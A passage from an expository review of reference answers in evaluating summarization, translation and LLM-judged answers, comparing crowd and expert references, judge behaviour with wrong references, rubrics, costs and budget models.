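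The researchers then hired six freelance writers through Upwork. The writers had experience with blog posts, website introductions or product descriptions, and they passed a trial with five articles. They summarized 100 articles in around 50 words each, as if for a news bulletin, and earned $4 for 12 to 15 minutes of work. Crowd workers rated 93% of a sample of their summaries as faithful, compared with 64% of the old references across both datasets.

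When Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues scored XSUM systems against the freelancers' summaries instead of the original references, the correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness changed from negative to clearly positive. They call this an initial study, and it covers one metric, one aspect of quality and 50 XSUM articles. It also doesn't compare experts with crowd workers, because the original references came from professional journalists writing for a website's readers. The freelancers' advantage was that they had read the whole article and knew they were meant to summarize it.

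People may not need to write the references. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used two-sentence summaries by language models in place of the existing references for three sets of human-rated summaries, including the two from Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues. With references from Qwen1.5-72B, ROUGE-L's average correlation with relevance ratings rose from 0.44 to 0.64, and BERTScore's rose from 0.43 to 0.73. References from Llama 2 70B gave similar results.

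The model-written references helped less with coherence, and on XSUM they made the automatic scores less accurate. ROUGE-L's correlation with coherence on XSUM fell from 0.68 to 0.50 with Qwen's references and to 0.37 with Llama's. XSUM's original references were already coherent, so replacing them had less room to help.

### Recent translation tests

By 2025, translation metrics that read only the source and the candidate had become competitive, so researchers had reason to ask whether references were still worth collecting. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that references still help. Large language models ranked whole systems well, but established metrics that use references were more accurate on individual segments.

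The value of a reference depends on whether it is correct. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, tested this by deliberately damaging references for translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean. They scored each machine translation against a human-corrected reference, then scored the same translation against a damaged version of that reference.

In one condition, the reference also included a neighboring sentence from the same document, which was fluent and on topic but not in the source sentence. The translation being scored didn't change, but its chrF score fell by an average of 13 points out of 100. Its score on MetricX, a neural metric with a 25-point error scale, worsened by about 7 points, a larger share of the scale. An unsupported detail added by an expert could have the same effect, because a system would lose points for correctly leaving it out.

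Kim and colleagues' most prominent finding, that swapping names in a reference doesn't lower metric scores, is harder to interpret. The swap raised chrF scores in 98% of cases, by 43 points on average, even though replacing names should remove matches. GPT-5.5, a language model, wrote the altered references, and it may have also changed the rest of each sentence to something closer to the machine translations.

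The organizers of WMT's 2026 test had no human references for ten language pairs. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) built substitutes by having seven models translate each document and using automatic quality scores to choose among the results. On 1,363 segments that also had human translations, the automatic metric chrF ranked 30 systems almost equally well with either kind of reference. Its Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.83 with the machine-made references and 0.82 with the human ones.

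That is a strong result for the substitutes, but it comes from one overlap metric at the system level, where small differences between references matter least. The machine-made substitutes also favored GPT-5.5, which supplied 23% of them and had the highest chrF score against them, although people ranked its translations eighth.

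## Expert references for language models that grade answers

A model judge avoids the worst problems of counting shared words, but it still has to decide which differences between the reference and the candidate answer matter. The person who wrote the reference usually had a view on which details were essential but seldom recorded it in the answer.

### How a judge reaches a grade

Huh and colleagues used LAVE's three-point scale, with GPT-4 as the judge and one reference per question. They adapted the worked examples in the prompt to cover both short and long answers.

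Take the blurry photo of a keyboard. The crowd's reference is "keyboard", and Gemini's candidate is "It's a laptop keyboard." The judge's task has four steps:

1. Read the question, "What is this?", which asks for an identification.
2. Look for the reference's content in the candidate. "Keyboard" is there.
3. Weigh the differences. "Laptop" appears only in the candidate, so it could be a useful detail or a mistake, and the judge has no photo to check.
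4. Write the rationale and the rating, probably a 3.

The describer's reference makes the third step harder because it also mentions the blur and some reflected light. Gemini's answer omits both, so the judge has to decide whether someone who asked "What is this?" needed to know about them.

The instruction contains no rule for such cases, so the judge has to infer one from the worked examples. In one, the reference answer to a weather question is "rainy", and the candidate describes a clear sky near sunrise or sunset. The candidate gets a 1, and the rationale given is that it doesn't mention rain, although the clear sky also contradicts the reference. In the example with the cartoon cats, missing details lower the rating to 2. Both examples show the judge searching the candidate for whatever the reference contains.

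The prompt also describes the reference as a "gold-standard" answer by an expert. Two of the references in its examples are single words, so Huh and colleagues probably used the same prompt for the crowd's answers. If so, the prompt did not indicate that "keyboard" came from someone who had to be brief.

*Inject or Navigate?* (2026), a study of questions about legal documents, gives its judge more explicit rules. The judge compares two candidate answers with a verified reference, checking key facts first, such as dates, amounts and the names of the parties. The prompt includes a warning that the reference may be terse, and it limits when the judge may penalize extra detail. The judge also sees each pair in both orders, which guards against a preference for whichever answer comes first.

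### How much the reference contributes

In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the value of a reference by taking it away from a language model that judged professional writing. They collected published fiction, essays, reports and contracts, and derived from each text an assignment that could have produced it. The original text served as the reference.

Thirty-six people with writing backgrounds rated nine models' work on 200 assignments. Feng and colleagues then paired the models' texts and checked whether the judge, GPT-5.2, preferred the same text in each pair as the experts. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

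| What the judge had | Fill a gap in a text | Expand an outline | Revise a draft | Write a full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete setup | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| No scoring criteria | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| No reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Removing the reference reduced the judge's accuracy most on the full writing task. The other tasks give the judge additional material, such as the surrounding text or an outline. The full task comes with only a brief instruction, so the professional's text is the judge's only example of a good result. Every percentage is even, which suggests 50 pairs per task. If so, 56% means 28 correct choices out of 50, which is not reliably better than guessing.

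The drop of 36 percentage points shows that having a good example helps, but Feng and colleagues didn't test references by less skilled writers, so it doesn't show whether an expert's reference helps more than a crowd worker's. In 10.5% of cases, the researchers also replaced the professional's reference with a model's text that had won a blind comparison against it.

### Correct, wrong and unrelated references

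The most detailed test of how judges use references comes from finance. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) worked with nine analysts at a financial services company, who wrote 160 questions with full worked answers. Many require calculations, such as the effect of a lease on a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark with references written by GPT-4. They found wrong answers or invalid reasoning in 15 of those 40 references and rewrote them.

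Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then judged answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human-written reference.

The table shows how well the judges' verdicts agreed with the human ones, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement).

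| Judge | Questions it had answered correctly: no reference | Same questions: human reference | Questions it had answered wrongly: no reference | Same questions: own answer | Same questions: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
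| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

A judge that couldn't solve a problem was almost useless at grading other models' solutions unless it had a correct solution to compare them with. Current models would solve more of these problems and so need the reference less often. But a benchmark for the strongest models has to include problems they get wrong, and the reference matters most for those.

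Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges deliberately bad references. Some came from a different question. In others, an editor kept the style of the correct reference but introduced an error that changed the final answer. The next table covers all five judges on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference | Agreement with human graders (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Human-written, correct | 0.69 |
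| GPT-4o's answer, which people had judged correct | 0.61 |
| From another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

An unrelated reference did no harm, probably because the judges could detect the mismatch. A plausible but wrong reference was much worse than no reference, mainly because it led judges to reject correct answers. Judges sometimes detected the error and still graded the answer correctly.

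The small gap between the top two rows suggests that a reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it. The margins of error are about 0.06 and 0.07, so some of the gap could be chance. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people can check a model's answers instead of writing their own. This works only if they check critically. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a university researcher's post, cites an experiment in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong.

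The study probably overstates the benefit of references. The human graders saw the same reference as the model judges and had to treat it as correct, so some of the agreement between them comes from following the same document. The effect on final answers should be small, because the study used questions with one clear solution. It could be larger for intermediate steps, since graders also had to reject a right answer if its steps disagreed with the reference. A fairer test would have experts grade the answers before seeing any reference.

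### When the reference conflicts with what the judge has learned

A judge may also fail to grade by its reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges on short factual questions by replacing the correct reference with a false one. For a question about a goalkeeper, they replaced the correct answer, Gianluigi Buffon, with either a plausible alternative (the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann) or a random person from the dataset who had nothing to do with football.

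The judge then graded two candidate answers, one that matched the new reference and one that gave the original answer. It was supposed to grade by the reference, so it should have accepted the first and rejected the second. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%.

On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o scored 98.5% with the original references and 49.8% with random false ones. The judges' most common mistake was to reject a candidate that matched the false reference. The drop almost disappeared when the false reference was an answer the judge itself had given. The judges could therefore follow the instructions, but gave priority to what they had learned in training.

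The loss of accuracy seems to be much smaller in newer reasoning models. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset in Lee and colleagues' results, although they write that accuracy fell substantially for every judge. On random SciQ swaps, a Qwen model trained to reason before answering fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the ordinary version of the same size fell from 98.6% to 49.3%.

*Task Matters* (2025) is more pessimistic and warns that stronger models could make the bias worse. It infers this from how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in other tasks. Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they tested GPT-5 as a judge, although GPT-5 is a slightly older model.

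When SciQ references were swapped for random ones, instructing GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its loss from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason first made it follow plausible false references more closely on all four datasets. It followed random ones less closely on three of the four, and its loss on SciQ grew to 66 points. An expert's mistake is more likely to be plausible than random, so asking a judge for a rationale before its rating, as Huh and colleagues did, may make it more likely to accept the mistake.

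Whether a judge should follow the reference depends on which of them is right. If a law changed last month and the expert knows it, a judge that relies on older training data will reject correct answers. But if the expert made a mistake, relying on training data instead of the reference helps. A judge that does perfectly on Lee and colleagues' test would also reproduce every error in the references it is given.

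A text-only judge has little basis for disputing a reference answer about a photo. It may have information from training about Blistex, but not about the color of one person's bedsheet. Lee and colleagues found that judges followed false references more readily on questions about fast-changing facts, where the judges' own information was probably weaker. For the same reason, a judge in VizWiz-LF would probably accept most of the reference's description of the photo.

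### Errors and omissions in the reference

A judge can copy an error from a reference, or mark down correct material because the reference omits it.

Omissions are the more likely problem with short crowd answers. GPT-4V's answer about the keyboard mentions a bright glare on the keys. The describer also saw reflected light, but the crowd's reference is only "keyboard". A judge with that reference could treat the glare as unsupported and lower the grade. It could instead check only for the word "keyboard", but then it would not penalize invented details.

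Copied errors in the details are more likely with long expert answers, because those answers contain more claims. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, a reference with eight claims has about a 15% chance of containing an error. An error in a long reference may affect fewer grades, though. If a describer gets the color of a tube wrong, the judge will misgrade only candidates that mention the color, whereas a wrong one-word reference affects every candidate. Crowd references also contain many errors of a different kind, such as "unanswerable" for a question that a describer could answer.

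Long references can also make a judge too strict with short but correct candidates, as Gemini's lower judge score with the describers' answers suggested. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports similar strictness in legal question answering, where a model graded GPT-4o's answers against official ones. The model agreed with human raters in 88.3% of cases. In 10.8% it failed an answer that they accepted, and in 0.9% it passed one that they rejected. Some of the wrongly failed answers were consistent with the facts but not specific enough for the judge.

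Clearer rules could prevent some of these mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues told their human graders to accept additional information unless the reference showed it was obviously wrong. Graders had to decide whether any missing information was crucial. When unsure, they could lean toward "correct" or mark the answer as unsure. They also had to report suspected errors in the reference but still grade as if it were right. Researchers could give a model judge the same rules and have experts review the references it flags.

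Another remedy is to give the judge the evidence behind the reference. The judge in *FinTradeBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial reasoning, checks facts against the financial data available at the relevant time, not against the reference answer. For a question about a photo, the evidence is the photo. In 2023, Mañas and colleagues found no significant benefit from giving the judge image information, but the answers they graded were only a word or two long. A paragraph-long answer contains many more details to check, and current models read images far better.

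### Reference answers and rubrics

Experts can also write down what a good answer must contain. Such a list of scoring criteria is called a rubric. For the Blistex photo, it might look like this:

| Criterion | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|
| Identifies the product as Blistex | Required |
| Explains that it is a lip balm | Small bonus |
| Mentions the sun-protection label | Small bonus |
| States a specific sun-protection number | Penalty, because the number is unclear in the photo |

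Gemini's answer, "This is a tube of Blistex lip balm", would pass and earn a bonus for "lip balm", which the describer never mentioned. The rubric separates essential details from optional ones and can reward facts that no single reference contains. But it has no criterion for color, so an answer that called the tube red would lose no points. A grader comparing that answer with the describer's "deep teal" would catch the mistake.

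Writing a rubric also forces experts to settle disagreements before grading starts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached the right conclusion without naming one legal provision. One examiner considered the provision decisive and gave the answer a 1, while another thought it was implicit and gave a 7. Three model judges gave 5.5 or 6. A criterion stating whether candidates must name the provision would have removed this source of disagreement, whereas graders using a reference answer that cited it could still differ on whether the citation was essential.

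The content of a rubric matters as much as its format. The criteria in *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for financial research, include citing sources for financial figures and defining uncommon acronyms. A finance professional could reasonably expect both, but an answer can cite a source and still misstate the figure in it. If neither the rubric nor the accompanying material supplies the correct figure, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges grade poorly in that situation unless they can solve the problem themselves.

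*VADE* (2026), a system for creating finance and law tasks, gives its judge a list of scored items and a reference analysis. Two professionals graded 60 answers with the same materials. They agreed with the judge on 96.7% of the 632 items but on only 81.7% of the whole answers. An answer passed only if it satisfied every item, so 21 disagreements about items led to different verdicts on 11 answers. Researchers who use long rubrics should therefore also check agreement on the final grade, or award partial credit so that a single disputed item matters less.

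In Feng and colleagues' test, removing the criteria lowered agreement on the full writing task from 92% to 72%, a smaller drop than removing the reference caused. This doesn't show that references are generally better than rubrics. The paper describes one evaluation prompt for each of the four tasks, so the criteria were probably fairly general, while each reference was specific to its assignment. Criteria written for each assignment might have raised agreement more.

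A reference answer is the better choice when a question has one correct solution and the judge needs to follow the working, as with the analysts' lease calculation. It is also useful when quality is hard to break into separate criteria. For an essay, a professional's text can show the judge how structure and style fit together. Overlap metrics also need a reference because they can't use a rubric.

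A rubric is better when many different answers would be good but experts can agree on what they all need to include. Blind and low-vision people can also help decide what a rubric requires of an answer about a photo, as they did for Garg, Tang and colleagues' product references.

The two can also work together, because an expert's answer already contains most of the facts that a rubric needs. In *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026), the judge builds something like a rubric as it grades. It extracts from a source text the claims needed to answer the question, then checks whether the candidate contains each one. An answer is graded partial if it misses a claim and incorrect if it gets one wrong. With this method, experts don't have to write criteria, but the selection of necessary claims depends on the model.

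## What expert answers cost and how to spend a fixed budget

The expert answers in VizWiz-LF cost about $1.82 each. Huh and colleagues paid describers their own hourly rates, which averaged $28, and an answer took 234 seconds on average:

$28 × 234 / 3,600 = $1.82

At that price, all 600 answers cost about $1,090 and took 39 hours to write. The describers' hourly rates had a standard deviation of $7.84. At average writing speed, an answer would cost $1.31 from a describer one standard deviation below the average rate and $2.33 from a describer one standard deviation above it.

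The $1,090 doesn't include Upwork's fees or the time the researchers spent recruiting and checking. If a second describer, paid at the same rate, had spent one minute checking each answer, the bill would have risen by $280, or about a quarter.

Expert answers to all 8,000 questions in VizWiz's test set would cost about $14,600. Answering all 31,173 questions in VizWiz would cost about $57,000 and take 20 describers around 100 hours each. Huh and colleagues say that skilled describers are hard to find as well as expensive.

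Expert references look cheaper when compared with human ratings. Huh and colleagues' main rating study took 60 hours of participants' time and covered answers from only three sources, while researchers can reuse references for every new model. After 20 models, writing the references would have cost about nine cents per scored answer.

### What crowd answers cost

Huh and colleagues quote 36 seconds for a crowd answer, which is the time workers spent on an answer in the original phone service. Users waited much longer for a first answer, partly because the system had to find a worker.

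Bigham and colleagues paid workers one to three cents for a job of three questions. At 36 seconds per question, workers earned between 33 cents and $1 an hour. Each answer a user received cost the researchers about 2.1 cents. That is close to the price of a whole job, probably because workers spent much of each job on old questions while they waited for a new one.

Fast answers could cost far more than expert ones. In a one-day follow-up with three users, Bigham and colleagues kept a pool of workers ready at $4.67 an hour. Users received a correct answer in 27 seconds on average, but they asked only 15 questions, so each question cost about $7.50. More users could have lowered the cost per question, and people building a dataset don't need workers on standby.

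Gurari and colleagues don't report what they paid for the VizWiz dataset's ten crowd answers per question, or how long the workers took. If the 36-second average also applies here, ten answers took 360 seconds, about one and a half times as long as one describer's answer. In that case, the crowd's answers were cheaper only because the workers' pay was low.

Ten crowd answers would cost $0.21 at the phone service's rate of 2.1 cents each, or $0.73 if workers earned $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage when Gurari and colleagues built the dataset. Above $18.20 an hour, ten crowd answers would cost more than one answer from a describer.

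### Experts in other fields

Other kinds of expertise can cost much more. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) estimates what it would cost to hire a qualified person to answer one question from each of several benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Hourly rate | Time per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | $10–20 | 2–3 seconds | $0.01–0.02 |
| BBQ (short questions about social bias) | $15 | 24 seconds | $0.10 |
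| GSM8K (grade-school math problems) | $33–55 | 3.7 minutes | $2–3.50 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | $35–60 | 12 minutes | $7–12 |
| AIME (a harder high-school math contest) | $45–100 | 12 minutes | $9–20 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | $100 | 35 minutes | $58 |

A GPQA answer costs about 32 times as much as a describer's because the hourly rate is 3.6 times as high and each question takes nine times as long. At $58 each, 600 GPQA answers would cost about $35,000.

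These are rough estimates. The rates for BBQ and GPQA are what people earned for work on those benchmarks, but the math rates are typical prices for private tutoring. The 35 minutes for GPQA is how long skilled people from other fields took with access to the web, so a specialist might be faster. But the estimates cover only solving the problem, and a benchmark also needs someone to write the question, explain the solution and check both.

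Less specialized professional work costs about as much as photo description. For customer-service tasks, Erol and colleagues used a wage of $20.59 an hour and a time of six minutes, which comes to $2.06 per task. The freelancers who wrote news summaries for Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues earned about eight cents a word, compared with about 4.4 cents for the photo describers.

### Crowd and professional translation

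Translation allows a direct price comparison because crowd workers and professionals can translate the same text. For *Systematic Comparison of Professional and Crowdsourced Reference Translations for Machine Translation* (2013), Zbib, Markiewicz and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers 2.5 cents a word to translate posts from Egyptian web forums into English. The posts already had professional translations, and the researchers put the price of those at 25 to 30 cents a word.

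Twenty-six workers translated about 567,000 Arabic words in four weeks. At the quoted rates, that much text would cost about $14,000 from the crowd and $142,000 to $170,000 from professionals. To catch cheating, the researchers displayed the Arabic as images and compared the workers' translations with Google's and Bing's. A native Arabic speaker also scored samples of each worker's output. The crowd's translations were less fluent than the professional ones and 10% shorter on average.

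The researchers used most of this text to train translation systems. A system trained on crowd translations needed about twice as much text to do as well as one trained on professional translations. Because crowd translations cost a tenth as much per word, reaching the same performance with them cost about a fifth as much.

They also tested a crowd translation as a second reference alongside the professional one. Using both raised BLEU by around five points, as expected, since a system's wording had more chances to match. It also widened the gaps between better and worse systems. Quadrupling the training text improved BLEU by 4.9 points with the professional reference alone and by 5.9 points with both.

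Zbib and colleagues conclude that the second reference makes improvements easier to measure reliably. Their numbers are weak evidence for this, because all the scores rose and the percentage improvement from the extra training text fell slightly, from 28% to 26%. The study also didn't compare BLEU with human ratings, so it can't show that the scores became more accurate.

### A simple model of the trade-off

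With a fixed budget, researchers can buy many cheap references or a few expensive ones. More references reduce random error because the test covers more questions, but they don't reduce bias, the average amount by which poor references raise or lower a model's score.

A simple formula combines the two:

expected squared error = *b*² + *σ*²*c* / *B*

Here *b* is the bias, *σ* is the standard deviation of scores on single questions, *c* is the cost of one reference and *B* is the budget. The budget pays for *B*/*c* questions, so the second term shrinks as the budget grows.

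This illustrative example assumes that *σ* is 0.4, the value for a model that gets 80% of questions right when each answer scores 0 or 1. It also assumes that crowd references have a bias of 0.05 and expert references have none. A crowd reference costs $0.28 (ten answers at 2.8 cents each), and an expert reference costs $1.82. The typical error in the table is the square root of the expected squared error.

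| Budget | Questions with crowd references | Typical error | Questions with expert references | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 89 | 0.066 | 14 | 0.108 |
| $50 | 179 | 0.058 | 27 | 0.076 |
| $100 | 357 | 0.054 | 55 | 0.054 |
| $500 | 1,786 | 0.051 | 275 | 0.024 |
| $1,092 | 3,900 | 0.050 | 600 | 0.016 |

The two options are equally good when

*B* = *σ*²(*c*<sub>expert</sub> − *c*<sub>crowd</sub>) / *b*² = 0.16 × 1.54 / 0.0025 ≈ $99

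Crowd references give the better estimate on budgets under $99, because 50 or fewer expert-answered questions are too small a sample. Expert references are better on larger budgets, since the typical error with crowd references never falls below 0.05, however many questions the researchers add.

The $99 budget above which experts are the better choice depends heavily on the assumed crowd bias. It would rise to $616 if the bias were 0.02 and fall to $25 if it were 0.10. It also depends on crowd pay, and would be $70 at $7.25 an hour with the original bias of 0.05.

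Expert references can also be biased. If their bias were 0.02, the threshold would rise to $117. If it were as large as the crowd's, the cheaper crowd references would be the better choice at any budget. Researchers shouldn't assume that the expert's bias is smaller when they use ROUGE, which followed human ratings less closely when the reference was a describer's whole answer.

Nobody has measured these biases for VizWiz-LF. Researchers could estimate them before placing a large order by buying both kinds of reference for a small set of questions, having people grade several models' answers, and comparing the average grades with the average automatic scores.

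### Why unequal bias matters most for rankings

Many researchers care less about a model's exact score than about whether it is better than another model. A bias that affects both models equally doesn't change which one ranks higher. Suppose two models would score 0.70 and 0.67 with good references, and poor references lower both scores by 0.05. The measured scores are then 0.65 and 0.62, and the order is still correct.

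If the references lower the first model's score from 0.70 to 0.65 and the second's from 0.67 to 0.66, the worse model ranks first. Adding questions would only make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking.

The formula for the gap between two models is almost the same as before:

expected squared error of the gap = (*b*₁ − *b*₂)² + *σ*<sub>d</sub>²*c* / *B*

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the biases for the two models, negative if the score is too low. The new *σ*<sub>d</sub> is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on the same question. It is often smaller than it would be if the models answered different questions, because a hard question tends to lower both scores.

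In VizWiz-LF, switching to expert references lowered the GPT-4 judge's average score for Gemini but not for GPT-4V. Unless this change in the gap between the models was due to chance, at least one kind of reference biased the scores in favor of one model.

A similar reversal appears in Zbib and colleagues' comparisons of systems trained on 400,000 words of either professional or crowd translations. Against professional references, the professionally trained system scored 22.6 BLEU and the crowd-trained system 20.1. In another comparison, which used both professional and crowd references, the crowd-trained system led 28.7 to 28.4. A system trained on crowd translations probably produces wording closer to the crowd's. The references may not explain the whole reversal, because the crowd-trained system in the second comparison had also been tuned to crowd translations.

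Length also contributed. When the researchers adjusted the professionally trained system to produce translations about 5% shorter than its professional references, its score against both references rose from 28.4 to 29.5. The crowd's translations were shorter, so adding them to the test gave an advantage to systems with shorter output.

### More questions or more references per question

Researchers who have chosen a type of writer still have to decide how many references to buy for each question. Random error comes partly from differences between questions and partly from differences between the people who answer them. Let *v*<sub>q</sub> and *v*<sub>w</sub> be these two variances. If each of *n* questions has *m* references, and the researchers average a model's scores over them, then

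variance of the overall score = (*v*<sub>q</sub> + *v*<sub>w</sub>/*m*) / *n*

A budget of *B* pays for *B*/(*mc*) questions. Substituting that for *n* gives

variance = *c*(*m* × *v*<sub>q</sub> + *v*<sub>w</sub>) / *B*

On a fixed budget, the variance rises with every extra reference per question, so it is best to buy one reference each for as many questions as possible. For example, suppose *v*<sub>q</sub> is 0.12 and *v*<sub>w</sub> is 0.04, which sum to the 0.16 used earlier. With $1,092, researchers could buy one expert answer to each of 600 questions, for a variance of 0.00027, or two answers to each of 300, for a variance of 0.00047. This supports Huh and colleagues' decision to collect one answer per question.

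Extra references make more sense when questions are scarce or when each new question adds other costs, such as human ratings. They also help when researchers need accurate scores for single answers, because averaging over several writers reduces the effect of any one writer's phrasing.

With overlap metrics, extra references can also reduce bias, because they supply other correct wordings. Zouhar and Bojar cite an earlier result for BLEU and an older generation of translation systems, where a test with 3,000 sentences and one reference each was about as good as a test with 100 to 200 sentences and six or seven references each. The smaller test used at most 1,400 references, compared with 3,000 for the larger one.

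Researchers can also collect more answers for some questions than for others. In *CrowdVerge*, Gurari and Grauman (2017) trained a program to predict from a photo and a question whether crowd workers would agree on an answer. They then requested more answers where the program predicted disagreement.

*Visual Question* (2016), an earlier version of the work, describes collecting one answer per question, but five for the questions with the most expected disagreement. The wording of the question was the most useful predictor of disagreement. The program predicted that people would agree on questions that began with "what room" and disagree on those that began with "why".

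The published method collected the same variety of valid answers with 14% to 23% less crowd work, typically. Gurari and Grauman estimated that this would save $1,800 and over 11 forty-hour weeks for more than 100,000 questions. The 2016 version gives the same $1,800 but more than 19 weeks, assuming that an answer takes 30 seconds and costs two cents.

Researchers with little money could first pay describers to answer the questions that the crowd labeled unanswerable, and keep the crowd's short answers for the rest. In VizWiz-LF, expert answers to the 230 questions with that label cost about $420, and describers were able to answer many of them.

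### An algorithm that adds and promotes references

Zouhar and Bojar wrote an algorithm for choosing the quality and number of references for each sentence. They assigned a cost and a usefulness score to each of their four grades of Czech translation.

| Source of the reference | Assumed cost | Assumed usefulness | Usefulness minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agency 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary agency 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
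| Higher-quality agency | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Translation scholars | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The costs are relative units, not real prices. The usefulness scores follow from how well each source's translations had worked as references.

The algorithm plans the whole purchase in five steps:

1. Assign every sentence a reference from the cheapest source.
2. Choose at random whether to add or promote a reference. A setting controls how often each happens.
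3. To add, pick a sentence and a source it doesn't yet have, and keep its existing references.
4. To promote, pick a new reference in the same way, but drop a less useful one for the same sentence. The dropped reference no longer counts toward the budget.
5. Repeat until the plan has used up the budget.

The random choice of a source favors those with a high value in the last column of the table. The weight of each source is

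weight = [1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(usefulness − cost)</sup>)]<sup>1/*t*</sup>

The temperature *t* controls how strong the preference is. Zouhar and Bojar set it to 0.5 in their main experiment. At that setting, if every sentence starts with a reference from ordinary agency 1, the first addition comes from the higher-quality agency about 50% of the time, ordinary agency 2 about 34%, and the scholars about 16%. At a temperature close to zero, the algorithm would almost always choose the higher-quality agency.

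The researchers ran the algorithm with different budgets and different balances between adding and promoting, and neither extreme was best. When the budget was two or three times the minimum, it was better to buy higher-quality references for some sentences than a second reference for every sentence. With more money, several references per sentence became more useful. At four times the minimum, the best plan used all four sources and gave some sentences more than one reference.

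Zouhar and Bojar also tested fixed combinations, in which every sentence had references from the same sources. The next table combines those results with the assumed costs. The correlations are averages over six metrics, with each metric's scores averaged over the references.

| References for every sentence | Assumed cost per sentence | Kendall correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary agencies | 2 | 0.145 |
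| Higher-quality agency | 2 | 0.154 |
| Translation scholars | 3 | 0.147 |
| Ordinary agency 2 and higher-quality agency | 3 | 0.166 |
| Higher-quality agency and scholars | 5 | 0.159 |
| All four | 7 | 0.166 |

Two well-chosen references at a cost of 3 did as well as all four at a cost of 7. But the differences are small, since a rise from 0.154 to 0.166 means the metrics correctly order about six more pairs of translations per thousand.

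Upgrading only some of the references also made the metrics more accurate, almost exactly in proportion to the share upgraded. A team that can afford better references for only a quarter of its sentences can therefore expect about a quarter of the accuracy gain from upgrading them all.

In another test, Zouhar and Bojar drew references at random from a larger pool that also included corrected versions of the four translations. Most of the improvement came from the first three references per sentence, and gains beyond seven were negligible.

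The budget results probably overstate how well the algorithm would work in a new project. Zouhar and Bojar chose the usefulness scores after seeing how well each source worked on the same data. A new team wouldn't know that the second most expensive source was the best. It could order a small batch of references from each source, check the resulting scores against human ratings, and use real prices instead of assumed ones.

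Mixing sources would also be harder for photo questions than for translations. Two translations of a sentence are usually similar in length, but the describers' answers were far longer than the crowd's. If half the questions had one-word references and half had paragraphs, short answers would score higher on an overlap metric in the first half and long answers would score higher in the second. Researchers could avoid this by asking every writer for the same amount of detail or by reporting scores for the two halves separately.

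## Cheaper ways to obtain references of near-expert quality

Researchers have options between a crowd worker's first attempt and an answer that an expert writes from scratch. They can collect several crowd answers and keep the best, pay someone to correct a draft, give a model the rules that experts follow, or have experts criticize a model's draft.

### Choosing among several crowd answers

Zaidan and Callison-Burch (2011), in *Crowdsourcing Translation*, had Mechanical Turk workers translate 1,792 Urdu sentences into English. Each sentence already had four professional translations, so the researchers could measure how close the crowd came. They worked in four steps:

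1. Collect four translations of each sentence, at ten cents each.
2. Have five workers in the United States rank the four by fluency.
3. Have other US workers correct the translations, which added ten edited versions per sentence.
4. Score all 14 versions with a formula and keep the best one.

The formula is a weighted sum of features of the sentence, the worker and the rankings. The features include how natural the English is, how much a translation differs from the others, and how long the worker has spoken English. The researchers also compared each worker's output with professional translations of a tenth of the sentences, and used the same tenth to set the weights.

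The table shows how closely each set of translations matched the professional ones. The last column shows how well six translation systems' BLEU scores against each set agreed with their scores against professional references (*r*², where 1 is perfect).

| Translations used | BLEU against professional translations | Agreement on system scores (*r*²) |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a translation program | 26.9 | 0.08 |
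| Average crowd translation | 28.1 | 0.60 |
| Crowd translation most similar to the others | 34.4 | 0.50 |
| Crowd translation that workers ranked best | 36.6 | 0.74 |
| Version chosen by the full formula | 39.1 | 0.77 |
| Professional translation | 42.4 | 0.81 |

The formula closed about three quarters of the BLEU gap between average crowd workers and professionals. The workers' rankings alone did almost as well when used to score systems. The margins of error in the last column are wide (0.07 to 0.26), so small differences there mean little. But the translation program's output was clearly a bad reference, even though its BLEU score was close to the average crowd worker's.

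The study shows that selected crowd translations can replace professional ones. It does not show that either kind produces accurate scores, because it compares crowd references only with professional ones, not with people's ratings of the six systems.

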